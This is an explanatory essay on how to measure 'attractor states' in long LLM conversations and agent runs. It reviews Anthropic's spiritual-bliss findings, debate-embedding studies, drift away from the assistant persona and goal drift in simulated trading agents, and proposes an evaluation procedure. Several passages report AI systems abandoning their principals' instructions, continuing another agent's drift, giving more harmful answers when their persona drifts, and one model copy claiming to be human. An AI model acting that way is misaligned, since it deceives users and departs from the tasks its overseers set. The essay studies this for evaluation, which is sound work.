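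The best-known conversational attractor is described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which covers the models' pre-release testing. The company connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and spiritual language, often with strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

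The card gives the 90–100% figure for the philosophical discussion and only "most" for the spiritual ending. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, merge the two by citing the card for the claim that over 90% of conversations went through the whole progression.

Whether conversations reached the spiritual phase also depended on the conditions. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before that phase. In automated safety tests, where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. Some of those tasks were harmful, and abandoning a harmful task for spiritual poetry is arguably an improvement, so the same pattern could need different labels in different tests.

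Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) repeats the experiment with more precise counts. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, all starting from some phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table adds approximate 95% intervals calculated from the 200 conversations.

| Model | End state | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | spiritual bliss | 32% | 26–38% |
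| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 66% | 59–73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | exchanges of single emoji | 57% | 50–64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% | 48–62% |

The bliss state did not occur in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. For a model with no cases in 200 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations that reach the state is about 1.5%. All these intervals assume independent conversations, so they are too narrow if conversations with the same opening tend to end in the same way.

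Other companies' models have their own patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of identical models talked for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. In one conversation where the instructions explicitly forbade this, the models started normally but had produced a branching decision system by turn 22. Under the same ban, all three conversations about climbing stayed on climbing, so the starting topic also mattered.

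The open model OLMo was less predictable. At one stage of its training, all five conversations ended in exact two-step repetition. For a later version, two of the five ended in meditative phrases and the other three ended differently. Two cases in five give a 95% interval of about 5% to 85%, so the experiment is useful for discovering regimes but can't measure how often each one occurs.

How an evaluator summarises transcripts also affects which patterns they find. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader measured repetition by how much a standard program could compress each model's transcripts. The most repetitive model's transcripts shrank by a factor of 57, but GPT-5.2's shrank by a factor of only 11 or 12, similar to those of many other models. Compression therefore detects verbatim loops but would miss GPT-5.2's habit of designing procedures in new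 words each time.

### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping studied conversations with more varied starting points. Two agents debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In *self-play*, both agents were copies of the same model, and in *mixed play* they were different models.

The researchers converted each message to an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They subtracted the average embedding for each topic so that debates on different topics could be compared. They then compared the embeddings of the last messages in different models' self-play debates.

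For model A, let W_A be the average squared distance of its end points from their centre. The separation score is

S_basin(A) = (average squared distance between A's end points and those of the nearest other model B) / W_A.

The scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model's end region is separate from its nearest neighbour. But the formula can be rewritten as

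S_basin(A) = 1 + W_B/W_A + D²/W_A,

where D is the distance between the two centres. The score can therefore never be below 1. Two models with identical end regions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

This doesn't show that the regions overlap, because two clouds of points in 384 dimensions can be separate even if their centres are close. The evidence for separation must come from the other results. In a two-dimensional projection, the average paths started in a shared region and moved towards different endpoints. The paths also separated when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions. The models also differed in style, with Claude Haiku commenting on the conversation itself far more than the others did.

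A separation score, even a perfect one, measures how far apart the end regions are, not how many starts lead to each, so it isn't a basin share. Ko and Geiping define a model's region by where its self-play debates end, so all of those debates count towards it. If half of them ended in mutual flattery and half in hostility, the method would treat them as one wide region. To measure basin shares, an evaluator would have to divide the end points into regimes, then count the debates in each.

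Mixed play shows why the state should include the other party. The two models' end points were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play, but the models did not move equally. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would in self-play and 1 means it moves all the way to its partner's end point, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Chance may explain part of this movement, because a self-play end point that happens to be unusually far from the partner's is likely to be followed by a closer one even if the partner has no influence. But models paired with Claude Haiku also began commenting on the conversation more, which suggests that partners do have some influence. A share measured with one simulated user may therefore not hold for another.

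### Drift away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift in a model's internal activations instead of its text. They recorded the activations of three open models, both when the models answered normally and when they played characters such as a pirate or a ghost. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average activations for the characters to the average for normal answers. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

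Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

This movement doesn't by itself imply an attractor. The content of the latest user message predicted much of the variation in the model's next position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), and Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. A model that simply responds to each message would return to its usual persona as soon as the user asked a coding question. But the user's messages also depend on the model's earlier replies, so the user and model could still keep each other in an unusual state. An evaluator could test this by changing the subject in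 a conversation that has drifted.

Drift also differs from unintended behaviour. Angel and demon personas lie at similar distances from the assistant persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used 2,750 openings to move one model along the axis, then asked it 440 harmful questions after each. The model tended to give more harmful answers at positions further from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis is therefore a useful warning sign, but an evaluator still has to label the behaviour itself.

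### Agents that lose track of a task

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an unintended regime in long tasks called *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall task. For example, a research agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needs, or an agent that checks answers may keep rejecting correct ones. Like a robot circling a shelf, these agents take steps that each look reasonable but don't advance the task.

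Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents recover once drift has begun. Their agents managed investments in a simulation, with instructions to maximise profit while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions. The drift score at each step was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit-aligned stocks − money in misaligned stocks) / total budget.

The score is 0 if all the money is invested as instructed and 1 if none is. An agent with 40% of its money in the right stocks and 60% in the wrong ones scores 0.6.

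Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0 for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continue it for ten steps. Several models that had not drifted on their own continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably corrected it.

For some models, the measured share of drifting runs therefore depends heavily on the choice of μ. It is close to zero if every run starts fresh, but can be large if agents inherit work from weaker ones. Even the near-zero figure is uncertain, because each experiment used only ten random seeds, and ten runs without drift rule out only shares above about 26% at the 95% level.

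Another version of the experiment shows that the state includes more than the context. After their goal changed, some agents put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Deleting the conversation would have left these holdings in place. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

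### The figures closest to a basin share

*Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) took the 1,000 longest conversations from a public data set of real conversations, gave each to DeepSeek-V3 and asked the model to express what it was "feeling". The replies formed five clusters. A simple classifier could partly predict the cluster from the conversation, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the model gave only one reply after each conversation, so the clusters describe immediate responses to an unusual question rather than patterns that conversations settle into.

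| Study | Starting contexts | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | phrasings of one open-ended instruction | 30 turns | share of conversations in each end state |
| Anthropic, 2025 | safety tests with assigned tasks or roles | up to 50 turns | about 13% enter the bliss state |
| Menon and colleagues | one drifted trading run | 10 further steps | average drift score |
| Ko and Geiping | 20 debate topics | 20 turns | distances between end points |
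| Lu and colleagues | simulated users in four subjects | up to 15 turns | average position on the axis |
| Wang and colleagues | human-written texts | 15 rounds | average similarity two rounds apart |
| *Mapping LLM attractor states* | 1,000 long user conversations | one reply | clusters of replies |

Anthropic's 2026 figures come closest to measuring basin stability. Each is the share of independent runs that end in a labelled regime after 30 turns. But μ covers only different wordings of an invitation to talk freely to another copy of the model, so the 55% for Mythos Preview doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see that outcome. The 13% from 2025 is more relevant to agents with tasks, but it is based on entries into the state and doesn't show how long the agent stayed there. It also depends on which tests Anthropic chose to run.

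### A feasible estimate

An evaluator could combine the best parts of these studies to measure, for example, how often a company's office assistant drifts from a task.

1. Fix the model version, instructions, sampling settings and tools, and specify who or what plays the user.
2. Draw starting contexts from μ, for example a random sample of logged tasks with their files and stored memories.
3. Fix a horizon, such as 100 steps or the end of the task, whichever comes first.
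4. Write the rule for each regime before looking at the results. Keep separate labels for runs that are still progressing and runs in which the software failed.
5. Run the agent once from each start in a copy of its working environment, and label where each run ends.
6. Save the complete state of the late runs, then restart them with new random seeds to test whether the pattern lasts.
7. Report the share for each regime with its interval, along with the start distribution and the horizon.

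For example, suppose 1,000 runs are checked at step 100, and 880 have finished properly, 40 have drifted and 80 are still progressing. The drifted share is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.8–5.2%, before any correction for the grader's mistakes. The evaluator then restarts each of the 40 drifted runs five times for another 100 steps. If 150 of the 200 continuations are still drifting at the end, about 3% of the original starts lead to drift that lasts from step 100 to step 200. Because the 200 continuations come from only 40 states, the evaluator should calculate the error for the 75% persistence rate from the 40 per-state averages. The evaluator should also continue the 80 unfinished runs.

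Existing studies have done several of these steps. Anthropic fixed a set of openings and a horizon and counted end states. Menon and colleagues used a precise drift score, which worked well as a label in one experiment where agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) adds an automatic check that marks a run as invalid when the test machinery malfunctions. It also separates agents that have lost the goal from agents that keep it but apply it to the wrong object. An evaluator could count these as two regimes because they need different repairs.

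None of these studies drew its starting states from a representative sample of an agent's deployment, including its files and memories. The restart test is also largely missing. Menon and colleagues came closest, but they restarted one drifted run produced by a different model, so their result measures whether agents recover from another agent's mistakes, not how long their own drift lasts. The test matters because a turn limit can make a brief lapse look permanent. Near the end of one of the 30-turn conversations, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to be human. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* pointed out that the other copy had just asked a question, so the conversation would probably have moved on.

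The 4% could mean that 4% of the tasks always lead to drift, or that every task has a 4% chance of it. A second check can distinguish the two and needs only 40 more runs. The evaluator reruns the 40 tasks that drifted, starting each from the beginning. All 40 would drift again in the first case, but only one or two would in the second. If the result is close to 40, the starting context largely determines the outcome, and the company can look for what those tasks have in common. If it is close to two, the starting states do not divide usefully into basins, and the company would do better to look for the step at which runs begin to go wrong.
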